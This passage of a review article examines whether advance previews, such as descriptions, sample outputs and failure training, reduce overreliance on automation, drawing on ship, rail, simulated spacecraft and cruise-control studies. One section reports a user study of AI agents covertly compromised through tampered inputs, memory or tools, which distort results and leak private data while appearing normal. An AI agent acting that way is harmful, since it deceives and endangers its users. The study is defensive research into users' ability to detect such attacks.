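# Do Advance Previews of an AI System's Behaviour Prevent Overreliance?

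## Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Overreliance on automation means acting on a machine's output, or leaving a task to the machine, when the machine is wrong or unsuited to the job. Underreliance means ignoring a machine that would have helped. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, encountered both problems in cockpits, on ships' bridges and in factories long before chatbots existed. One proposed remedy is a preview, meaning any information about a system's behaviour, or any sample of it, that a person receives before relying on the system. Previews range from a paragraph in a manual to an hour of practice on cases where the system fails. Reading experiments that test whether previews work requires attention to wording, because a preview can change what people feel about a system without changing what they do with it.

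### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the vocabulary dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse.

Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, describes a laboratory version of this decision, in which people running a simulated pasteurisation plant could control a pump themselves or hand it over to an automatic controller.

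Misuse is overreliance on automation. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its watch officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the cable to the ship's satellite antenna had come loose within an hour of leaving Bermuda. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, and the autopilot, which nobody had programmed to detect the switch, stopped correcting for wind and current. The officers kept trusting the display even when an expected buoy did not appear and lookouts reported lights that did not belong on the planned route.

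The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line lists the officers' overreliance on the automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. It also describes how the second officer had learned the system by reading the manuals, watching colleagues and operating the equipment under supervision, all in routine conditions. This preview probably gave him very little experience of malfunctions.

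Disuse is failing to use automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley put much of the blame for disuse on false alarms, and on designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the hazard is. If a hazard is present on 1 occasion in 1,000, and an alarm catches every hazard but also sounds on 2% of safe occasions, it will give about 20 false alarms for every true one. A person who learns to ignore the alarm will nearly always be right to do so, but will also ignore it when the hazard is real.

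In January 1987, a Conrail freight train ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and 16 people died in the collision. The NTSB's *Rear-end Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94, the Colonial* (1988) lists the muting of a warning whistle in the freight locomotive among the contributing factors. The probable cause was the freight engineer's impairment from marijuana, together with the absence of automatic backup devices.

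Abuse occurs before the operator uses the system, when designers automate functions and managers deploy the automation without regard for the consequences for human performance. On 6 January 1996, a Washington Metro train overran the Shady Grove station on slippery rails and struck a parked train, killing its operator. At the previous station, the train had stopped partly beyond the platform, missed its speed instruction and defaulted to a limit of 75 mph instead of 59. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* to the transit authority, managers had made automatic driving the standard mode in all weather without fully understanding the control system. They had also ended routine manual driving, so operators had no chance to stay in practice.

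Parasuraman and Riley point out that abuse can lead to misuse and disuse. Abuse also limits what previews can do. A warning about slippery rails might have informed the train's operator, but it could not have restored the discretion that policy had taken away.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

These four categories describe what people do. Lee and See use trust to explain why they do it, and define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

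They place this attitude in a sequence borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Information and experience shape a person's beliefs, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Many things can keep trust from leading to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but still work by hand because there is no time to engage it.

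Self-confidence also affects whether people use automation. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Lee and Moray that operators left automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Two people who trust a machine equally can therefore treat it differently. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people also rely on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time, lightening their workload, or finding out what a model can do.

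Lee and See trace trust to three kinds of information, which concern the automation's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it does it. For a navigation app, this includes its record of predicting arrival times. Process is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation, such as the app's use of live traffic reports. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. A cyclist using an app designed for cars, for example, is using it outside its intended purpose.

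People also infer one of these from another. They guess at an app's method after watching it perform well, or predict how well it will perform from knowing what it is for. Lee and See report an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators read a description of an automated system's purpose and began with a high level of purpose-based trust. A description can thus produce trust before there is any performance to observe, which is useful if the description is accurate but worrying if it overstates the system's abilities.

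Lee and See describe how well trust fits a system in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's actual capability. Trust that exceeds the capability is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If the navigation app's reliability drops from 95% to 60% and the driver's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A driver with high functional specificity trusts the app's routes but not its arrival times. A driver with high temporal specificity stops trusting the app in a tunnel and trusts it again at the far end.

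Discrimination describes a user's behaviour, specifically how well they tell the cases where the system is right from those where it is wrong. Calibration in the loose sense, where a user's overall trust matches the system's overall reliability, does not guarantee discrimination. A driver who knows only that the app errs on one trip in five is well calibrated in this sense but cannot tell which trips it will get wrong.

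### What a questionnaire can and cannot detect

Many experiments ask participants how much they trust a system. Their answers measure an attitude, but cannot by themselves establish overreliance, which depends on what a person did and whether the system was right at the time. A score of 6 out of 7 could reflect sound judgement or overtrust, depending on how good the system is. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore treat overreliance as an action, giving the example of a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole despite having the expertise to act differently.

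A 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, discussed by Lee and See, found a gap between people's ratings and their behaviour. Participants completed a questionnaire meant to measure their tendency to complacency, which is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers caught 53.4% of the failures and low scorers caught 18.7%. Anyone who had used the questionnaire to identify over-reliant participants would therefore have picked the wrong ones. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

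Lee and See also cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but then left the automated aids unused more often. In this case, the self-reports concealed underreliance.

Trust ratings can still help explain a change in reliance once researchers have observed one. But a study that reports only that a preview raised or lowered trust does not show whether people then made fewer mistakes.

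### Four kinds of preview

Previews differ in what they give the user to work with, and they come in four kinds.

A description can tell the user, in words or figures, what a system does and how often it fails (performance), how it works (process), and what it is for (purpose). It takes little effort to provide, but the user has to accept it without proof and work out what to expect in particular cases.

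Example outputs show the user what the system produced on earlier cases, perhaps with its errors marked. They give information about performance, and their value depends heavily on which examples are chosen. Ten successes would leave a very different impression from ten failures by the same system.

In practice with feedback, the user works through cases with the system and then learns which outputs were right. It is often part of onboarding, the instruction or practice that people receive before they start work with a system. Practice takes more time than reading, but the user makes decisions and learns which of them were wrong.

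A computed prediction is a forecast of an AI system's behaviour that software produces from measurements of the system. Before a conversation starts, for example, the user might see an estimate of how a chatbot will tend to behave. The prediction comes from a measuring procedure rather than from what a developer chose to write in a description, and it can be wrong in different ways.

All four come before reliance begins, unlike the remedies that have received most of the recent attention. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, found that work on overreliance on generative AI had concentrated on explanations, expressions of uncertainty and "cognitive forcing functions", which are design features that make a user stop and think. These remedies generally accompany a particular output, whereas a user sees a preview in advance and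 has to remember it.

### Two accounts of what a preview does

Previews are meant to prevent overreliance by improving the user's mental model, a working idea of how a system behaves and when it fails. If designers supply nothing, new users will form this model from advertising, other machines or early successes that happened by luck. Passi and colleagues report evidence that people's mental models of generative AI form early and have long-term effects, which is a reason to intervene early. The hopeful hypothesis is that a preview corrects the mental model, which gives the user's trust the right level and specificity, so the user keeps accepting good outputs and starts rejecting bad ones.

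A preview may fail to prevent overreliance because the user doesn't absorb it, or because the user absorbs it but lacks the time to act on it. Researchers can test whether users have absorbed a preview by measuring behavioural calibration, which is how closely a user's beliefs about a system's behaviour match its measured behaviour.

The last step is the hardest, because the user has to recognise that a particular output is of the kind the preview warned about. If the preview warns that a transcription program gets surnames wrong, the user can find the surnames and check them. If it gives only an accurate error rate, such as one word in five, the user can decide how much to trust the transcript overall but can't tell which words to check.

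The rival hypothesis is that a preview only raises or lowers people's overall trust in a system. A list of failures would make them wary of everything it produces, and an impressive demonstration would make them comfortable with all of it. Lee and See's account of how people take in information gives this some support. They argue that providing information is not enough to produce appropriate trust, because people process it partly by analysis, partly by analogy with things they already know, and partly by feeling. In their model, feeling influences analysis more than the reverse. An itemised list of weaknesses may therefore leave people with little more than a sense that the system is unreliable.

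False information can also have an effect. Lee and See cite a study by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which people tended to respond more slowly to an alarm, but gossip that it gave fewer false warnings than it did counteracted this tendency.

Some advocates of previews describe their aim in terms that fit the rival hypothesis rather well. Visser and colleagues summarise a proposal by another group, de Visser and co-authors, for "trust dampening", which means showing people examples of failure, a performance history or the system's limitations, on the grounds that humans tend to expect too much of machines. Dampening may well reduce overreliance, but Visser and colleagues object that lower trust reduces all reliance, including the helpful kind. They argue that users need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on a system, so that they stop relying on it if, and only if, doing so would be wrong.

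Visser and colleagues suggest treating distrust as a separate dimension rather than simply as low trust. A person could then have a good deal of both, using the system freely while watching for trouble, and a preview might make people more watchful without making them less willing to use the system. The idea is attractive, but Visser and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have done little to test it.

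If a preview corrects users' mental model of the system, they should accept fewer wrong outputs and at least as many right ones. If it only changes their trust, acceptance of both should rise or fall together. Trust ratings cannot distinguish these two hypotheses, since trust might drop after a warning in either case. Trust can also rise with no gain in understanding. In one study, users who saw a computed preview of a chatbot's personality trusted it more but anticipated its behaviour no better.

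### Two measures, and 100 cases

Telling the hypotheses apart therefore requires measuring both the rate of overreliance, which is the share of wrong outputs that users accept, and the rate of underreliance, which is the share of right outputs that they reject. Passi and colleagues present the same information as the percentage of correct outputs that users agree with and the percentage of incorrect outputs that they disagree with. Either pair works, but both of its numbers are needed, as an invented example shows.

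Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly, and a user accepts or rejects each answer. Because the questions are yes-or-no, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one. The user therefore decides correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Before any preview, the user accepts 72 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Rejecting the other 8 wrong answers brings the total to 80 correct decisions. The table compares this user with the same user after three imaginary previews.

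| Effect of the preview | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct decisions (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preview | 72 | 12 | 60% | 10% | 80 |
| General caution | 60 | 9 | 45% | 25% | 71 |
| Better discrimination | 72 | 6 | 30% | 10% | 86 |
| Reassurance only | 78 | 18 | 90% | 2.5% | 80 |

The cautious user catches 3 more errors but rejects 12 more good answers, and so ends up 9 decisions worse off. A study that measured only overreliance would still count this as a success, because overreliance has fallen from 60% to 45%. The preview has made the user less likely to accept any answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A simple index of this discrimination is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, which is 30 percentage points both without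 a preview (90 − 60) and after the cautionary preview (75 − 45).

Better discrimination doubles the index to 60 points, and the user makes 86 correct decisions. This is the only row in which the user does better than the AI would alone, which is 80 correct. Passi and colleagues recommend that comparison as a practical test of appropriate reliance, in which the person and the AI together should do better than either would separately. By that standard, the user without a preview adds nothing to the AI, because they catch 8 of its errors but also overrule 8 of its correct answers.

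In the reassurance case, the user accepts nearly everything and presumably feels better about it, so a satisfaction survey would miss the problem. Overreliance rises from 60% to 90%, but the user still makes 80 correct decisions because accepting 6 more good answers offsets accepting 6 more bad ones. A study that measured only accuracy would therefore find no effect.

The example also shows why an overall match between trust and reliability is too weak a goal. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) describes calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly with a system's capabilities and performance, as reflected in the absence of both misuse and disuse. The user without a preview accepts 84 out of 100 outputs from a system that is right 80 times. That is close to a perfect overall match, yet the user accepts most of the system's errors. A user who accepted exactly 80 outputs, picked at random,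 would on average accept 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones and make 68 correct decisions, fewer than anyone in the table. Misuse and disuse can both disappear only when trust fits the individual case.

Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they are not. General caution prevents 3 wrong acceptances and adds 12 wrong rejections, so it reduces total harm if accepting a bad output does more than four times the harm of rejecting a good one. That is plausible in some medical or industrial settings. As systems improve, though, caution makes users reject more good outputs for each error they catch. If the AI were right 95 times in 100 and caution lowered both acceptance rates by the same 15 points, the user would lose about 19 good answers for each extra error caught.

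Both measures also assume that somebody knows which outputs were right, and that each output is wholly right or wholly wrong. Passi and colleagues point out that generative AI often violates both assumptions, since a long answer can be partly correct and there may be no agreed answer to check it against. Accepting an output also does not always mean relying on it, because the user might have reached the same answer anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some experimenters therefore collect the user's own answer first and count how often people switch to the system's.

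"Appropriate" reliance is also hard to define because it can be judged by its outcome or by its strategy, a distinction Passi and colleagues take from Fok and Weld. If a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure and defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, deferring is plainly the correct strategy, even in the rare case where the AI is wrong and the outcome is a failure.

Most studies, like the two measures here, judge reliance by outcome, so some of what they count as overreliance is reasonable behaviour by people who could not have known the AI was wrong. In the 100 cases, a user who cannot tell which answers are more likely to be right, and whose unaided accuracy is below 80%, does best to accept every answer. That user makes 80 correct decisions and has an overreliance rate of 100%.

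## Operators told about or shown an aid's failures in training

A company that installs an imperfect aid can tell its operators that the aid sometimes fails, or let them experience the failures during training. Training takes more work than a one-sentence warning because it requires staged faults, hours of practice and someone to point out afterwards what went wrong. Psychologists have compared the two approaches mainly in simulators, where they can control when the aid fails and record how the operator responds.

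### Errors seen and errors explained

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked students at Cameron University to judge whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated detector also gave a verdict. The students began with a high opinion of the detector, but after watching it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable detectors.

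So seeing errors lowered trust without making it more accurate, probably because mistakes are much more conspicuous than correct answers. A student who sees the detector report a soldier in an obviously empty field may remember that slide better than the twenty it got right.

Dzindolet and colleagues also found that teaching students why the detector might err prevented the loss of trust. These students trusted the detector more and relied on it more, even when the detector's performance did not justify it.

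This could happen because the explanation gives the reason for the errors but not their frequency. Suppose students are told that tree shadows sometimes look like a human figure. A false report beside a tree, which before seemed like a sign that the machine was broken, now seems like an understandable slip. But the explanation would be equally true of a detector that errs on 1 slide in 20 and of one that errs on 8 in 20, and a student who finds the reason sensible may assume that the errors are rare. In Lee and See's terms, the students drew a conclusion about performance from information about process.

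If the same explanation had mainly improved discrimination, by making students doubt reports of soldiers near trees in particular, reliance on the detectors that did not warrant it should have fallen. Some students may still have used the explanation that way.

Telling people how often an aid errs may work better than telling them why. In another experiment, researchers gave 24 people an aid for combat identification (telling friend from foe), varied its reliability, and told half of the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their general readiness to follow the aid more appropriately than the others did, which is a useful improvement in calibration, though not necessarily in discrimination.

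### The air supply of a simulated spacecraft

Most warnings about automation state that the aid can fail and that the operator should check it, but give no reliability figure. A research group at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a process-control simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system to test whether adding real failures to such a warning helps.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes a system in which five subsystems keep a cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within set ranges. The subsystems run automatically until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a sensor that gives false readings. An automated aid then sounds an alarm, displays a diagnosis and lists the steps for dealing with the fault. The operator carries out the steps by hand and sends a repair order from a menu. If the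 diagnosis was right, the repair takes effect after 60 seconds.

The operator can also investigate without the aid, using tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes. Each stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears again after 10 seconds, which gives the experimenter a record of everything the operator looked at. Meanwhile, the operator has to write down one reading every minute and click on a symbol that appears at unpredictable moments, so checking the aid competes with other work.

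Researchers can use the click record to distinguish complacency from commission errors. Complacency is a pattern of skipping relevant readings before acting on a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues listed the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and scored operators on the share they opened, so opening three of five scored 0.6. A commission error is a single event in which the operator orders the wrong repair because the aid recommended it. Operators who check nothing make no commission errors as long as the aid is right, though even those who check everything can make one.

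There is also the omission error, in which the operator overlooks a fault because the aid raised no alarm.

### Training with false diagnoses

In the Berlin group's first experiment, which Manzey, Bahner and Hüper reported in 2006, 24 people worked with the simulation. All were warned that the aid might fail, but only some saw it fail in training, when it detected a fault and gave the wrong diagnosis. For the others, the aid worked properly throughout training.

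In the test that followed, participants who had seen the staged false diagnoses in training verified the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only been told that the aid could fail. They were still somewhat complacent.

It is less clear whether the training also reduced commission errors. In their summary of the experiment, Bahner and colleagues credit the training with better checking but do not mention any fall in commission errors. One would expect the training to prevent some wrong repairs, because it made people less complacent and the participants who followed a false diagnosis during the test tended to be the complacent ones, but this is an inference from two separate findings.

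While the aid was reporting no fault, participants who had experienced false diagnoses checked the system no more than the others. They had learned to question the faults it reported, but they still assumed nothing was wrong when it reported none.

### Training with missed alarms

For their own experiment, Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following the procedure. They taught the students to find and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they introduced the aid, told all the students that it could fail, and warned them to cross-check it.

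The training with the aid contained ten faults. The aid detected and correctly diagnosed all ten for one group. For the other, it correctly diagnosed eight and raised no alarm for the remaining two. To make sure that students in the second group noticed the misses, the experimenter had them write down every fault and told them after each 20-minute unit how they had done.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, which gave operators time to relax. It missed fault 10, worked again for faults 11 and 12, missed fault 13, and gave a false diagnosis for fault 14.

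| What the researchers measured | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Share of relevant readings opened to verify a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
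| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

(For the last two measures Bahner and colleagues found no difference between the groups, so the table gives the figure for all participants.)

The students who had experienced missed alarms opened about a third more readings during quiet periods, which helped them when the aid failed to report fault 10. Four out of five students who had only been warned overlooked that fault, even though they had heard that same day that the aid could fail and an experimenter had told them to cross-check it.

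The experiment shows that staged failures added a great deal to a warning, at least for the first missed alarm. Every student received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning itself helped. Without it, the 80% might have been 95%.

By the second missed alarm, the students who had experienced failures in training had almost lost their advantage, because those who had only been warned had improved. One failure during the test had apparently taught the warned students about as much as two failures in training had taught the others. Skipping the training and letting people learn on the job would therefore be reasonable if the aid's mistakes do little harm. In a spacecraft or a chemical plant, though, the first undetected fault may do serious harm, so the training is useful mainly because operators can learn from failures in a simulator first.

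The training had no measurable effect on how students responded to the false diagnosis. About 74% of them ordered the wrong repair, split almost equally between the two groups, even though the aid had already missed two faults during the test. The students trained on failures had by then experienced four missed alarms in total.

The samples are small. The 18.2% rate is 2 people out of 11, so one student behaving differently would have changed it by about 9 points. The gap at the first missed alarm is too large for a change of that size to erase. The lack of a difference in commission errors is weaker evidence, because each student faced only one false diagnosis, and a modest benefit could easily go undetected in an experiment with 23 people.

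### Why checking does not always prevent a commission error

Students who caught the false diagnosis had checked the aid more thoroughly beforehand. During the first nine faults, when the aid was working perfectly, they opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for students who followed the false diagnosis. This is a correlation, and careful people may differ from careless ones in other ways, but it supports the idea that complacency is one cause of commission errors.

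About 20% of the students who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong, but followed it anyway. Incomplete checking was therefore not the only cause of the wrong repairs.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three ways an operator can make a commission error. The operator may not check enough to find the evidence that contradicts the aid. They may find the evidence but discount it, perhaps by supposing that the sensor is faulty. Or they may look at the evidence without taking it in.

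Training that makes people check more corrects only incomplete checking. An operator who opens every graph but interprets each one in light of the aid's diagnosis needs different help, such as practice in making a diagnosis before seeing the aid's. A researcher who measured only clicks would count this operator as a success.

This may help explain why reviewers have sounded more pessimistic than the Berlin experiments would suggest. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies on both problems, concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which leads to omission and commission errors. It finds both problems in experts as well as beginners, and links complacency to situations where several tasks compete for the operator's attention.

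The two bodies of evidence are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". Staged failures led operators to check more and, for a while, to make fewer omission errors, but they did not eliminate either kind of error. "Simple practice" also includes a lot of training in which the aid never fails, and there is little reason to expect that to help, because the operator is mostly practising agreeing with the aid.

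### A specific weakness, a habit or general distrust

A staged failure could teach an operator to distrust the aid altogether, to check it routinely, or to watch for one particular weakness. In the first two cases, an operator who has experienced missed alarms would be expected to check the aid's diagnoses more carefully as well, whereas in the third the extra care would be limited to missed alarms.

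In the Berlin experiments, failures in training affected only how people checked the function that had failed. People checked diagnoses if they had seen false ones in training, and checked for missed alarms if they had seen those. Bahner and colleagues connect this with what Lee and See call functional specificity. They regard it as a good sign, since an unreliable alarm alone is no reason to doubt an aid's diagnoses.

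If an aid can both miss alarms and give wrong diagnoses, but training covers only the missed alarms, operators learn to watch for those and still trust the diagnoses too readily. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function the aid performs.

In a later experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an automatic system for repairing faults. The system was fully reliable for some, tended to miss faults for others, and tended to misdiagnose them for the rest. A week later, they all spent three hours using a system that failed in both ways. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they encountered a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more operator errors than missed faults did.

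That difference makes sense because when an aid misses a fault, it gives the operator no wrong answer, and rising temperatures or falling pressure may eventually reveal the fault. A wrong diagnosis comes when the operator wants an answer, and it looks exactly like a right one. If a training programme has time for only one type of failure, these results support covering wrong diagnoses.

The 45 participants also started the test with different levels of trust, depending on what they had experienced in training, but these differences disappeared during the session. In another experiment with a similar result, researchers trained 40 people on a system that was either 100% or 50% reliable, then tested them on one that was either 100% or 60% reliable. The training had little effect on their performance or complacency, but working with a highly reliable system in the test made people complacent.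 People seem to judge a system by how it performs while they are using it, which is sensible, but it means that each later success can weaken the effect of a preview of failures.

Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affected operators more strongly than experience of the aid working well. This suggests that even an occasional staged failure during normal work might preserve what the training achieved. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans.

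General distrust did appear among the students who searched for camouflaged soldiers, and Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier process-control experiment, by Muir and Moray, in which distrust of one function spread to others. The Berlin simulation may have discouraged such general distrust. Its aid had two visibly separate functions, raising alarms and naming faults, and operators who doubted either could check it against independent readings instead of ignoring it. The students received a single verdict on each slide and could compare it only with the slide itself.

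The Berlin simulation also gave people rather coarse knowledge. They learned which function to watch but not when it would fail, so they had to check constantly to catch a rare event. Lessons about particular regions of failure, such as one kind of image that an AI system gets wrong, aim to give people more specific knowledge.

Constant checking has drawbacks, but the experiments provide little evidence about them. Bahner and colleagues did not report whether the students trained on failures did worse on their other two tasks or rejected any correct diagnoses. Their results show less misuse of the alarm function but do not establish whether there was more disuse.

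### Caution after deception by AI agents

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of learning from failure to AI agents, programs built on large language models that carry out tasks such as sorting email or comparing job applicants. They built a platform called HAT-Lab, where people worked with agents that an attacker had supposedly compromised by tampering with their inputs, memory or tools. The agents then gave users distorted results or passed on private information while appearing to do their jobs.

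The 303 participants each completed three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. The introductory tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the work, and nobody told them the experiment was about security. Afterwards they said whether they had noticed anything unusual.

Few had. Li and colleagues gave some participants a one-time notice about risks at the start, which is a preview in the form of a description, and these participants noticed 8.6% of the attacks. Only 24% of people noticed the notice itself. With a reminder beside every response the rate was 20.0%, and with an alert that interrupted the work when an output looked suspicious it was 25.0%. (The text and the tables give different sizes for the three groups, so the comparison is best treated as approximate.)

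Over 90% of the people who had noticed an attack while receiving reminders or alerts said they would be more cautious in future. Li and colleagues conclude that experience with simulated attacks teaches users effectively, and propose a "security flight simulator" to provide it.

The comparison with flight simulators is good, but pilots have to fly after their training, whereas HAT-Lab had no second round in which people who promised to be careful met another compromised agent. The 90% figure also leaves out everyone who noticed nothing, who most need the lesson.

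Other results from the same experiment give reason to doubt that a promise of caution would change much, because participants' self-reported caution was a poor predictor of whether they noticed an attack. Before the tasks began, 75.9% of participants said that they often checked AI output. Those who reported frequent checking noticed 8.26% of attacks, and those who reported less frequent checking noticed 8.22%. In a separate analysis, participants who noticed an attack had reported slightly higher vigilance than those who did not, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

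Past experience of failure was linked to slightly better detection. People who had run into problems with AI before, or were unsure whether they had, noticed 9.52% of attacks, against 5.04% for people who reported none. This fits the view that people learn something from experiencing a failure that they don't learn from hearing about one. But observant people may also be more likely to have noticed earlier failures. Even the first group missed about nine in ten attacks, so it was still poorly protected.

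Li and colleagues see a gap between awareness and action in a task involving a medical report. Participants rated this task the most dangerous of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. But they gave these ratings in a survey after the tasks and may not have been thinking about the danger while they worked, which weakens the evidence for a gap.

A participant counted as having noticed an attack if they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked about anything unusual. That answer doesn't show whether they rejected the agent's output, corrected it or handed it in anyway. The Berlin experimenters, by contrast, could count wrong repairs. A comparable test of HAT-Lab would bring people back some weeks later, give them a mix of compromised and honest agents, and count both the distorted results they accepted and the sound ones they refused.

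Such a test would need to include the people who missed the attacks the first time. Many of them trusted AI agents more after the session than before, and the increase was often larger among those who had received reminders or alerts. Some took the warnings as evidence that the system was protecting them. Until the researchers explained the deception, these participants had spent 20 to 25 minutes with agents that seemed to work.

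## Drivers given accurate or flattering descriptions of driving automation

Few people who buy a car with driving automation get the hours of practice with staged failures that the Berlin operators had. Most learn from a manual, a brochure or trial and error. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry report that dealers spend about 30 minutes handing over a new car. What buyers read may therefore be their only preview of how the automation behaves.

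The simplest system in these experiments is adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver chose and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver has to step in if it misses a motorcycle near the edge of the lane or fails to brake for a stationary car. Other systems also steer, and the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) warns that these may give the impression that the car can drive itself.

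### Three descriptions of one cruise control

In 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems of Chemnitz University of Technology published an experiment on the effects of inaccurate descriptions. They chose 51 drivers from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description of adaptive cruise control, and another read an idealised description that left out the system's potential problems. The third group's description added warnings about problems that never occurred. All the drivers then used an identical system to drive the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

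Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that trust and acceptance rose steadily among correctly informed drivers, even though the system sometimes failed. Drivers who had read the idealised description started with slightly more trust, but their trust fell from drive to drive and did not recover. The unnecessary warnings lowered trust at first, but trust then grew much as it did in the correctly informed group.

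The system and the route were the same for everyone, so the failures alone cannot explain why trust rose in one group and fell in another. Beggiato concludes that failures need not damage trust if drivers know about them beforehand. This makes sense, because when cruise control fails to respond to a stopped car, a driver who expected the failure sees that the description was accurate. A driver who didn't expect it learns that the system has a flaw and that the description was incomplete.

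Drivers who read the idealised description gradually lost trust in the system, while those who read the accurate one did not. It is not obvious that this loss of trust was bad for safety. As the first group used the system, their mental models converged on that of the correctly informed group, so they ended up with a fairly realistic idea of it but liked it less.

### Attention before the failure

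The more important result for overreliance comes from a visual side task that drivers worked on throughout each drive. Beggiato counted how often they completed it, reasoning that drivers who expect trouble will set it aside.

Correctly informed drivers did less of the side task in situations that the cruise control might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only on later drives, after they had encountered the problem once.

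This is good evidence that a description can do more than make people wary. These drivers did less of the side task at the right moments, whereas general wariness would have made them do less of it for the whole drive. Work on the side task measures attention, though, and a driver who looks up in time may still brake too late.

The informed drivers' advantage mattered most at the first encounter, because the uninformed drivers then learned from experience much of what their description had left out. The Berlin students showed a similar pattern with missed alarms.

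### Warnings that experience does not confirm

Drivers who had read about problems that never occurred tended to drop them from their mental models of the automation. By the second drive, these drivers were already less alert to the situations they had been warned about.

Forgetting a false warning does no harm, but for a long time drivers can't tell a false warning from a true one about a rare problem. If a limitation shows up on one drive in 100, about 90% of drivers will not have encountered it after ten drives. Ten uneventful drives are therefore almost as likely if the warning is true as if it is false, so they give the driver very little reason to discard it.

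In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues asked fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control to read the owner's manual and then drive the same route with the system ten times over two months, in real traffic. The manual described the system's limitations correctly, but the limitations that drivers did not experience tended to disappear from their mental models.

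Trust in the on-road study followed the power law of learning, in which each doubling of experience brings about the same proportional improvement, so most of the change comes early. Trust, acceptance and learning levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and 3.5 hours at the wheel, and did not decline afterwards. Beggiato attributes this stability to the thorough information drivers received beforehand. That fits the simulator results, but everyone in the on-road study had read the manual, so there was no uninformed group for comparison.

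Based on these results, Beggiato recommends periodically reminding drivers of limitations they have not encountered, for instance on the car's display. Beggiato also recommends concealing nothing, because more information is better in the long run and even excessive warnings lower trust only temporarily.

The advice to give more information is harder to accept in full. The drivers given unnecessary warnings regained their trust by using the system, which the experiment had them do three times. A car owner with the same doubts might switch cruise control off and never learn that the doubts were unfounded. In a doctoral thesis on driver assistance, DeGuzman (2023) also questions whether training focused on limitations is practical, given how many there are to learn and remember.

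### Introductions that raised or lowered trust

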